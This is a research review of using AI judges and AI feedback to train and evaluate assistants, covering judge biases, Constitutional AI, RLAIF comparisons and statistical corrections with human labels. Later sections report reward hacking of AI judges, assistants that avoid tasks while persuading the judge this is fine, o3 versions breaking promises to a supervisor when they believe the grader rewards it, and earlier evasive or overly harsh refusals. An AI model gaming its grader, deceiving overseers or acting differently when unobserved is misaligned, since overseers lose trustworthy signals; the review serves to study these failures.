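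AI judges can also influence human raters. When raters in Zheng and colleagues' study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of something false.

AI judges are not independent of each other either. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes using a panel of different models instead of one. A panel should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks, such as LongCat's preference for its own answers. It won't remove a preference that most of its members share, and in Soumik's tests, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta all strongly favoured formatting. Voting can even strengthen a shared preference, as it does when human raters share a bias.

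The tests can also miss such a shared preference. *Replacing Judges with Juries* evaluates judges on one set of prompts by treating Chatbot Arena votes as the truth. Arena voters also favour headings, lists and bold text, so a panel that overvalued formatting could score well. Zhou and colleagues' experiment has a similar gap, because they discarded rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the original human preference. This removed pairs that the rewriting had spoiled, but it would also have removed pairs on which the bias changed Gemini's choice. The remaining pairs probably understate any bias that other judges share with Gemini.

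Judges can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading answer. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, including answers to elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. It often repeated the error in the answer it was judging. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then judge with its own solution for reference, the number fell to 3 of 20. This remedy is useful for questions with a correct answer, provided the judge can solve them.

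### Contested questions and expert fields

On contested questions, an AI judge that passes a test against all raters combined may reflect only the most common view. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different opinions. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

The researchers found signs of the same problem in real ratings of whether conversations with an AI were safe. Four AI judges passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters. A judge that has to pass 13 tests may fail one by chance, and the three failures aren't independent evidence because they all involved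 the same people's labels. Still, the pooled result alone would have given a developer no reason to investigate.

Zhou and colleagues tested for prejudice by adding a statement of identity, such as "I am black", to the start of the better answer. Statements about race reversed 13% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 26% of o4-mini's and 55% of one reward model's. These figures are hard to interpret because a judge might mark the answer down because it is strange for an assistant to announce its race. Adding an equally irrelevant sentence about something else would have helped to distinguish that reaction from prejudice.

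Tests in expert fields suggest that an AI judge can be good at some parts of a task and poor at others. Calderon and colleagues compared models with trained raters who scored photographs of skin lesions for features related to melanoma. All the models passed on features involving colour, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In another dataset, experts used ten criteria to assess the emotional support that AI models gave to queer young people. All six AI judges passed on sensitivity, but only one or two passed on five other criteria, and none passed on the remaining four. The failures often involved emotional intelligence or understanding the young person's situation.

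These models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, a developer who wants AI labels in a specialist field should test the judge on each criterion separately and in each language the assistant will use. Yang and colleagues worked mainly in English, so their results may not hold for the same judges in other languages.

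## Training assistants on AI labels instead of human labels

Agreement rates show how an AI judge scores existing answers. During training, the assistant writes new answers and is rewarded for the ones the judge scores highly, so a judge that does well in tests may still train an assistant badly. A more direct test is to train assistants on each kind of label and compare the results.

### Constitutional AI

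The best-known early attempt to train an assistant on AI labels replaced only the human labels about harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make an Anthropic assistant harmless without collecting any such labels. They began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it usually helped with harmful requests too. They wrote a separate set of 16 principles about harmlessness for each of the method's two stages.

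In the first stage, the model rewrites its own harmful answers:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt that tries to provoke a harmful reply. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers draw a principle at random and tell the model to criticize its answer accordingly. The model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
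3. They tell the model to revise the answer in light of the criticism. The new version advises against the plan.
4. They repeat the criticism and revision with newly drawn principles, until each prompt has four revisions. They then train a fresh model to imitate the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, an AI judge supplies preference labels:

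1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. The judge, another language model, receives the conversation, both answers and a principle drawn at random. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. The researchers record the probability that the judge assigns to each answer, so the label shows when the choice was close.
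4. They train a reward model on these labels together with human labels about helpfulness, then train the assistant against it as in RLHF.

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the labels. The model that wrote and revised the first answers had also been trained on human labels. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a developer can train an assistant without any human preference labels.

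Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants in open-ended conversations found those trained with AI labels less harmful than equally helpful ones trained entirely on human labels. The assistants trained with AI labels also explained their objections to harmful requests, while the others often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that".

This doesn't show that the AI judge recognized harm better than people did. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked crowdworkers only about harm, and they rewarded evasive answers. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive reply if both were equally harmless. So the assistants trained on the old labels had learned a different standard from the one used in the test. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap. The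 constitutional assistants also had a head start because they had already learned from the revised answers.

After too much training on AI labels, the assistants became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance to most of their answers to provocative prompts, telling users that they were valued and cared for. The labels were too confident when the AI judge reasoned step by step before choosing. Assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the labels' probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

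### A direct comparison on three tasks

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study presented at ICML in 2024, directly compared AI labels with human labels on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. The human labels came from OpenAI's summarization data and the public Anthropic dataset. The AI labels came from PaLM 2 Large, which judged the same kinds of response pairs. PaLM 2 Large is a Google language model and had not been through reinforcement learning. The assistants being trained were much smaller PaLM 2 XS models.

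The labelling prompt for summaries described the task in detail, much as instructions for human raters do, and included the post and both summaries. The AI judge first explained which summary was better, considering coherence, accuracy and coverage. The researchers added this explanation to the prompt, asked for the preferred summary and recorded the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2". Because the judge's choice sometimes depended on the order of the summaries, they presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, compared with 56% for PaLM 2 XS.

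The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train an assistant. Human raters ranked the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. For the third task, they instead marked each reply as harmless or harmful. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first assistant won.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
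|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in the table was statistically significant. AI labels did better on the harmlessness task. Raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the assistant trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

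Because human raters decided these results, parity means the two assistants did equally well with raters. It doesn't show that their answers were equally accurate, and a habit that both assistants learned because raters preferred it would not appear as a difference between them. Length may have been one such habit. Both trained assistants wrote summaries averaging just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. When the researchers estimated win rates against the starting model for summaries of equal length, the rate fell from 71% to 59% for the assistant trained on AI labels and from 73% to 61% for the one trained on human labels.

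The researchers also read some of the summaries themselves. The assistant trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, where the assistant trained on AI labels didn't, though the latter was sometimes less fluent. But when raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not significant.

The researchers chose which version of each assistant to evaluate from several candidates, partly by asking a language model which did best and partly by reading a dozen examples. AI judgement could therefore have influenced which version of the RLHF assistant the raters saw, even though it was trained on human labels.

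### A judge no larger than the assistant

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the assistants it helped to train, so they might have improved only because the labels came from a more capable model. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summarization experiment with labels from PaLM 2 XS. These matched human labels only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78% for PaLM 2 Large, but the resulting assistant beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons.

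They also had the small judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. The resulting assistant beat the starting model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful replies. For helpful replies, the judge and the starting assistant were exactly the same model, so the gain can't have come from a stronger judge.

These results suggest that agreement with raters does not reliably predict how useful labels will be in training. The reward model trained on human labels matched 79.3% of held-out human choices between summaries, and the one trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels matched 74.2%, but raters liked the resulting assistants equally. A simpler labelling prompt produced a more accurate reward model (77.9%) but a worse assistant. The researchers conclude that the only real test of a reward model is to train an assistant with it and have people evaluate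 the result.

### Could the assistant have just imitated the judge?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) argues that much of the apparent success of AI feedback arises because a model that can recognize a good answer can often write one too. Developers of open models commonly trained them to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained them on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage improved the models, but it was also the first time they had learned anything from GPT-4.

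The researchers tested this by training several open models in three ways on the same prompts. The first version imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. The second imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's preference labels on the rest. The third imitated GPT-4's answers. Adding GPT-4's labels often raised a model's win rate by more than 10 percentage points compared with only imitating GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better. When a model had already imitated GPT-4, training it on GPT-4's labels improved it little or not at all. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

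One explanation is that a judge labelling preferences can only pick the better of the answers available. If a weak assistant writes two poor answers, it can't learn from the judge's choice what a much better one would look like. The researchers illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Training on labels for its own answers improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more.

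An important weakness in this evidence is that the model that wrote the answers or labels also judged the finished assistants, without any human judges. Sharma, Keh and colleagues point out that this should favour the assistants trained on its labels. However, it could also favour assistants that imitate the judge's writing, through the preference leakage found in tests of AI judges. Human raters might have ranked the two kinds of assistant differently.

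Lee and colleagues' results partly fit this criticism. Their starting model had learned to summarize by imitating Reddit users, and raters preferred the AI-trained assistant's summaries to the users' own 79% of the time, so those examples left much room for improvement. But the assistant that improved by learning from its own scores had no stronger model to imitate. A developer with access to a strong judge should probably try training the assistant to imitate the judge's answers before paying for a second stage of training on its labels.

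Sharma, Keh and colleagues don't extend the criticism to human feedback. People often find it much easier to choose between two detailed answers than to write a better one, but a language model may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one. Human labels can therefore teach an assistant to write answers that its human teachers lacked the time or knowledge to write.

### Newer experiments and mixed labels

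More recent work often combines human and AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used trusted human labels to guide AI labelling on a much larger scale for its reward model, which scored highly on RewardBench 2. A review, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), describes another hybrid that researchers developed after finding that AI feedback alone could make answers more harmless but less correct.

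Pooling AI and human labels without correction may not help. Lee and colleagues tried it on summaries and did no better than with human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as systematically different from human ones and uses a set of human labels to correct them, which produced better results than training on the uncorrected mixture. The correction brings the AI labels closer to the raters' judgements, so presumably it would also restore any bias that the raters share.

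Human labels are still useful for training strong reward models. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 human-labelled examples covering general, scientific, programming and multilingual tasks. Reward models trained on them scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, the test with checkable answers, and 82.4% on another test, about 10 points above the best earlier reward models. The earlier models differed in more than the source of their labels, so this doesn't establish that people label better than AI judges.

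A small experiment from August 2026 shows that the result can depend on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* compares 50,000 original labels from the Anthropic dataset with labels from a program that reads a language model's internal activity. Four people made 250 comparisons for each pairing of assistants. They preferred the assistant trained on the machine-made labels when one training method was used, but preferred the one trained on the original labels when the method was direct preference optimization, which was more sensitive to label errors.

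### Answers that convince the judge without being correct

A small amount of training can improve an assistant even when the judge is imperfect. Longer training is riskier because it gives the assistant more chances to find wrong answers that the judge accepts.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) tested training on AI labels using grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct solution. Training then made it more likely to write the kinds of answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the original judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

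The accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer in a short format that left little room for reasoning. This was deliberate, since a judge can overrate an assistant only to the extent that the assistant makes mistakes:

gap = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

The gap here is the judge's acceptance rate minus the true accuracy. If 80% of answers are wrong and the judge accepts 90% of those and all of the right ones, the gap is 72 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason at length and got about 84% of problems right, the gap was only 9 points.

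The new errors also misled models that had played no part in the training. Zhou showed these models the answers, and the table gives the share of wrong answers that each accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepting | 44% | 55% |

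Requiring three judges to agree reduced the problem but didn't solve it. When Zhou used that panel as the reward, the share of the assistant's wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, also accepted wrong answers more often. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for being correct, the judge's acceptance rate wasn't inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's scores caused the problem.

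In a repeat with Gemma as both assistant and judge, only three of five runs showed the same inflation.

### Stronger judges and longer training

Wang (October 2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern when the judge was a separate model that stayed the same throughout training. The assistants were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was again grade-school mathematics. The table shows results for the smaller assistant on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

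| Size of the Qwen2.5 judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Larger judges within a model family were harder to fool, but training with even the largest did not make the assistant more accurate. One answer that the largest judge accepted had the right number of pictures drawn by each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

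Wang also trained the assistants with a reward for correct answers. This raised the larger assistant's accuracy by about 5 points, so the training method alone doesn't explain why it failed to improve clearly under the judges. The smaller assistant gained little from either kind of reward, so its lack of improvement can't be blamed on the judges. But its accuracy collapsed under the weakest judge, which didn't happen under the correct-answer reward.

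These were all tiny models by current standards, and developers have better ways to check arithmetic. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found comparable behaviour on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, treated the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to predict those scores, then used the judges to train assistants. Some of the judges reasoned before giving a score, and others gave one immediately.

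Assistants trained with judges that scored immediately earned rising scores from their own judge but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Assistants trained with judges that reasoned first earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that these assistants had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that doing so was appropriate. This strategy worked even though the researchers had added a rule to the judging instructions to prevent answers designed to win high scores.

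It also worked on a judge outside the experiment. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular test in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, one of these assistants beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several leading models, despite having only 8 billion parameters. Before the assistants were trained, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree, so an ordinary agreement test would have given little warning.

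### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the assistant's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even with the assistant's answer still visible, compared with 72% when it was merely told to recalculate the problem. It could already solve most of the problems, but seeing a plausible solution had misled it. Answering first also greatly reduced GPT-4's mistakes in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test.

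Zhou then based the reward on a stricter version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the assistant's answer. In three training runs on Qwen3-4B, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflated scores, but the assistant's accuracy still barely changed.

Having the judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test, Zhou selected the answer a judge rated best from 16 attempts. Writing a solution first reduced the gap between the judge's verdicts and the true results from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion. The method also works best when two answers either match or don't, since writing its own poem won't necessarily make a judge better at assessing someone else's.

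Another possibility is to give the judge an opposing argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a second criticizes it and the first replies before the judge decides. This could expose a mistake the judge would have missed, provided the critic finds it and the judge doesn't give more weight to the reply.

### Models that learn what their grader rewards

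An assistant may happen to give answers that score well, or it may learn to act on its beliefs about what scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated the second possibility. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

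Ordinary tests can't easily detect this behaviour, because a model that follows its developer's wishes acts the same as one that follows its grader when the developer and grader favour the same action. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

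| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. It often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. There was a similar upward trend when the disagreement was about harmless coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, although its strength varied between tests.

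The results come mainly from coding tasks and don't show how the released o3 behaves. The grader in the documents was an automated system for scoring code, not an AI judge choosing between answers. Still, Højmark and colleagues expect the strategy to be useful wherever a model can work out what earns a reward. An assistant that had learned it could follow an AI judge's principles closely during training and tests, then ignore them when it believed it wasn't being graded.

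### Failures that also occur with human labels

Most of these problems can also arise with human feedback. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people while barely changing accuracy, much as self-play did with AI judges. Bai and colleagues saw stock reassurance after too much training, and earlier assistants had similarly learned evasive replies from crowdworkers' labels. A model that acts on its beliefs about its grader could do so whether the grader's scores were based on labels from people or from an AI judge.

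A reward model could learn the wrong preferences even from correct human labels. The models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations on their rewritten pairs. A reward model also becomes less reliable as the assistant's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. Developers can avoid this by having an AI judge score the new answers directly, as Lee and colleagues did, whereas collecting new human labels throughout training would be slow and expensive.

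The clearest difference is that some answers that fool AI judges probably wouldn't fool people. A person who had asked for a story would notice immediately that the assistant hadn't written one, even if GPT-4.1 gave the answer a high score. Developers can catch failures like this by having people read a small sample of the assistant's answers during training. A quick reading is much less likely to catch an error like the total of 31 pictures, because the reader would have to do the sum to check it.

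## Where human judgement remains when AI supplies the labels

People still have to write an AI judge's instructions, find out how far its verdicts differ from people's, and decide which pairs to send to a person instead. A developer that stops buying human preference labels in bulk therefore still depends on human judgement, though from fewer people.

### Who writes the standard

Anthropic's researchers wrote two short lists of principles for the first Constitutional AI experiment. The company's current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is much longer and explains how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Several Claude models commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text. Seventeen named outsiders, including a priest and a bishop, also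 gave detailed comments. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document directly in training, including to rank answers.

The constitution had two lead authors, even fewer than the 20 or so crowdworkers who supplied most of Anthropic's early preference labels. But the two could revise their work over several drafts, and they published their reasons, which preference labels don't record. Outsiders can therefore argue with the constitution, although not everyone finds it easy to read. Askell and colleagues wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic thinks the public can't follow the document, it should have written a version people can.

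OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose October 2026 version groups its guidance under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and show care for those their work affects. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

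The same update removed much of the detailed guidance on style, which leaves more to interpretation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version broadly similar to the old one, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

Companies have made some attempts to involve the public. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback while OpenAI was testing how well its models followed an earlier version of the spec. Such feedback doesn't necessarily give users a say in what the spec requires.

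In 2023, for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI assistant and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of this public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. But the researchers still chose the participants, removed irrelevant proposals, merged similar ones and reworded the rest. They also favoured proposals with broad support, so the method was of little use on questions that divide the public.

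### Who writes the rubrics

A constitution applies to every prompt, while a rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain. Some rubrics are written by specialists. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote the criteria and decided how many points each was worth. An AI judge then checks answers against those criteria. Physicians know things that crowdworkers don't, but two good physicians may still disagree about whether a clear warning matters more than a follow-up question.

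AI models can draft rubrics too. Lambert's *Lecture 7* shows instructions for a model to write 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, with up to 5 points for each fact or quality and deductions for common mistakes. A person still chose the kinds of criteria and the range of points for each.

Many rubrics come from contractors. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Some write rubrics, some grade them, and some use them to judge chatbots' answers. They face many of the same pressures as raters. One retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail at. After her time limit per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she began asking Copilot and ChatGPT for help. AI can therefore influence the grading standard as well as the labels, even when a developer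 has paid for human expertise.

### Whether written criteria remove rater bias

Written criteria can remove a bias if the people who write them recognize it. Chatbot Arena voters favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. But Askell and colleagues write that being helpful doesn't mean pleasing the user, and they worry about making Claude obsequious. A judge that follows their document should mark down a flattering answer even if most users would vote for it.

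Criteria also make trade-offs visible. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives 5 points for warning of a dangerous interaction, 3 for clear language and 3 for kindness. An answer with only the warning gets 5 points, while a clear and kind answer without it gets 6. If kindness were worth 1 point, the answer with the warning would win by 5 to 4. Raters who compare whole answers weigh the same qualities without stating how, and each may weigh them differently. With a rubric, one person's weights determine every label for that prompt, so a poor choice no longer averages out across raters.

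How the judge interprets the criteria matters too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI judges checked 5,000 answers against an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Kappa was 0.42, close to the 0.46 that corresponds to 73% agreement between two human raters. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. For example, o3 thought an educational explanation of loan-underwriting algorithms broke the rules because it had no financial disclaimer, while another judge found no violation.

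The prompts deliberately set values against each other, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary prompts. But developers most need a written standard for difficult cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues more generally that gaps and contradictions in these documents leave a lot of discretion to whoever ranks the answers.

Some judges are also stricter than others. In *SpecEval* (2025), GPT-4.1 was the strictest judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most lenient, with little difference between documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each also scored its own answers slightly higher when applying its own company's document. As with human raters, strictness cancels out when one judge compares two answers, but a preference for certain answers does not cancel out.

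Vague criteria leave the most room for a judge's biases. A rubric in Lambert's lecture, for a prompt about a museum exhibition, requires "exactly five distinct artifacts", which anyone can count. It also has a vaguer criterion that rewards engaging language that stimulates curiosity. A judge biased toward headings and confident wording can reward both under that criterion, and the label will still appear to follow the rubric. Developers can give a draft rubric to several judges and rewrite the criteria on which they disagree, though this won't reveal a criterion that all the judges misread in the same way.

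### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

Collecting more labels from the same AI judge can't reveal its bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate the quality of an answer from the judge's preference for a style of presentation, just as human preference labels can't show whether raters overvalue length. One solution is to vary the presentation while keeping the content fixed, but someone then has to decide which differences are only presentation. Another is to check the judge against a small number of trusted labels.

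Suppose people would prefer a new assistant to an old one in 50% of comparisons, but an AI judge prefers it in 58%. The estimate from AI labels will be about 58% whether there are 1,000 of them or a million. Estimates from human labels are centred on the right figure but are less precise, because there are fewer labels. With 1,000 human labels, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 47% and 53%.

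The developer can combine the two by having the judge label the same 1,000 pairs as the people:

corrected win rate = judge's rate on all pairs − (judge's rate on the human sample − people's rate on the human sample)

On average this gives 58 − (58 − 50) = 50%. Statisticians have used similar corrections in surveys since the 1970s, and the version for AI predictions is called prediction-powered inference.

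The result's precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 15% of pairs, the judge must wrongly favour the new assistant on 11.5% and the old one on 3.5% to produce the 8-point bias. The difference between the two labels then has a variance of 0.15 − 0.08² = 0.144 per pair, compared with 0.25 for a human label alone. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the variance rises to 0.294, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

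A weight solves this problem by controlling how much the judge's labels influence the estimate:

weighted win rate = people's rate + w × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate on the human sample)

If the judge prefers the new assistant more often in the human sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contains unusually favourable pairs, so the formula lowers the human figure to compensate. Setting w = 1 gives the full correction, while w = 0 uses only the human labels. When AI labels are plentiful, the best weight is the covariance between the judge's labels and people's, divided by the variance of the judge's labels. This weight is about 0.72 with 15% disagreement and 0.41 with 30%.

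| Method | Variance per human label | Standard error with 1,000 human labels | Human labels needed for the same precision without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.250 | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| Full correction, 15% disagreement | 0.144 | 1.2 points | 1,740 |
| Full correction, 30% disagreement | 0.294 | 1.7 points | 850 |
| Best weight, 15% disagreement | 0.124 | 1.1 points | 2,010 |
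| Best weight, 30% disagreement | 0.209 | 1.4 points | 1,200 |

With the best weight, even the poorer judge helps a little. In practice, the developer must estimate the weight from the same human sample, which removes some of the gain.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a correction for one assistant may be wrong for another. In the example with 15% disagreement, the judge favours the new assistant in 93% of the comparisons that people say it won and 23% of those they say it lost. If the judge has the same error rates for a third assistant that people prefer 70% of the time, it will favour that assistant 72% of the time (0.93 × 70 + 0.23 × 30), a bias of only 2 points. Subtracting the earlier 8 points would give 64%, which is further from 70% than the uncorrected figure.

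*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes accounting for the judge's error rates in the estimate. Here that would recover the right figure, since (72 − 23) / (93 − 23) = 70%. But error rates can change from one assistant to another, particularly if one has learned to write answers that fool the judge, so a developer would need new human labels to check them. Most evaluations either treat the judge's output as the truth or make only rough adjustments, such as averaging over several prompts.

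### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how many human labels an AI judge can replace in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate at judging a model's answers than the model is at producing them, even the best correction of the judge's labels can't reduce the number of true labels needed from humans by more than half, no matter how many AI labels the developer collects. A developer who needed 10,000 human labels without the judge would still need at least 5,000 with it.

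To see why, consider a model that answers 95% of questions correctly. A judge that accepts every answer will be right 95% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee any saving. The most that each true label can be worth, compared with using true labels alone, is:

largest saving = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model, which gives the limit of two. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Bigger savings are therefore possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

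The researchers tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on human comparisons from MT-Bench. The possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged LLaMA 2 7B, a much weaker model.

The proof also assumes that the developer picks items for true labels at random. It doesn't cover the win-rate example, because the judge's 85% agreement is higher than the assistant's 50% win rate, which is why the best weight could slightly more than double the value of the human labels there. But the formula still applies to comparisons, and the result is discouraging. If two assistants are evenly matched and the judge favours neither overall, the judge would have to match 97% of human labels to make each human label worth ten.

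Human raters don't agree with each other nearly that often. Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time because each independently picks the more popular answer 84% of the time. Because the human labels are noisy, even a perfect judge that always picked the more popular answer would match only 84% of them, and with its help each human label would be worth at most 1.9 labels.

Using the judge without a correction is riskier. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. In the worst case, it could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores differed by almost 30 points. A judge can do particularly badly when the models it scores are better than it is. Suppose each question has two options, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge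 will mark those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model will get the lowest score.

### Training on corrected labels

Correcting a win rate helps a developer evaluate an assistant, but doesn't change the labels used to train one. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* extends the correction to training. One of its methods adapts direct preference optimization:

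1. An AI judge labels a large set of pairs. People label a smaller set, and the judge labels that set too.
2. The developer calculates the usual training loss, a measure of how badly the assistant fits the labels, on the large set.
3. On the smaller set, the developer calculates the loss once with the AI labels and once with the human ones. The average difference estimates how much the judge's bias has distorted the loss, and the developer subtracts it.
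4. The two sets may contain answers from different models, so human-labelled pairs count for more if they resemble the pairs in the large set.

The correction applies to the loss as a whole and doesn't identify which individual AI labels are wrong. In theory, it needs fewer human labels when the AI judge and the human raters seldom disagree.

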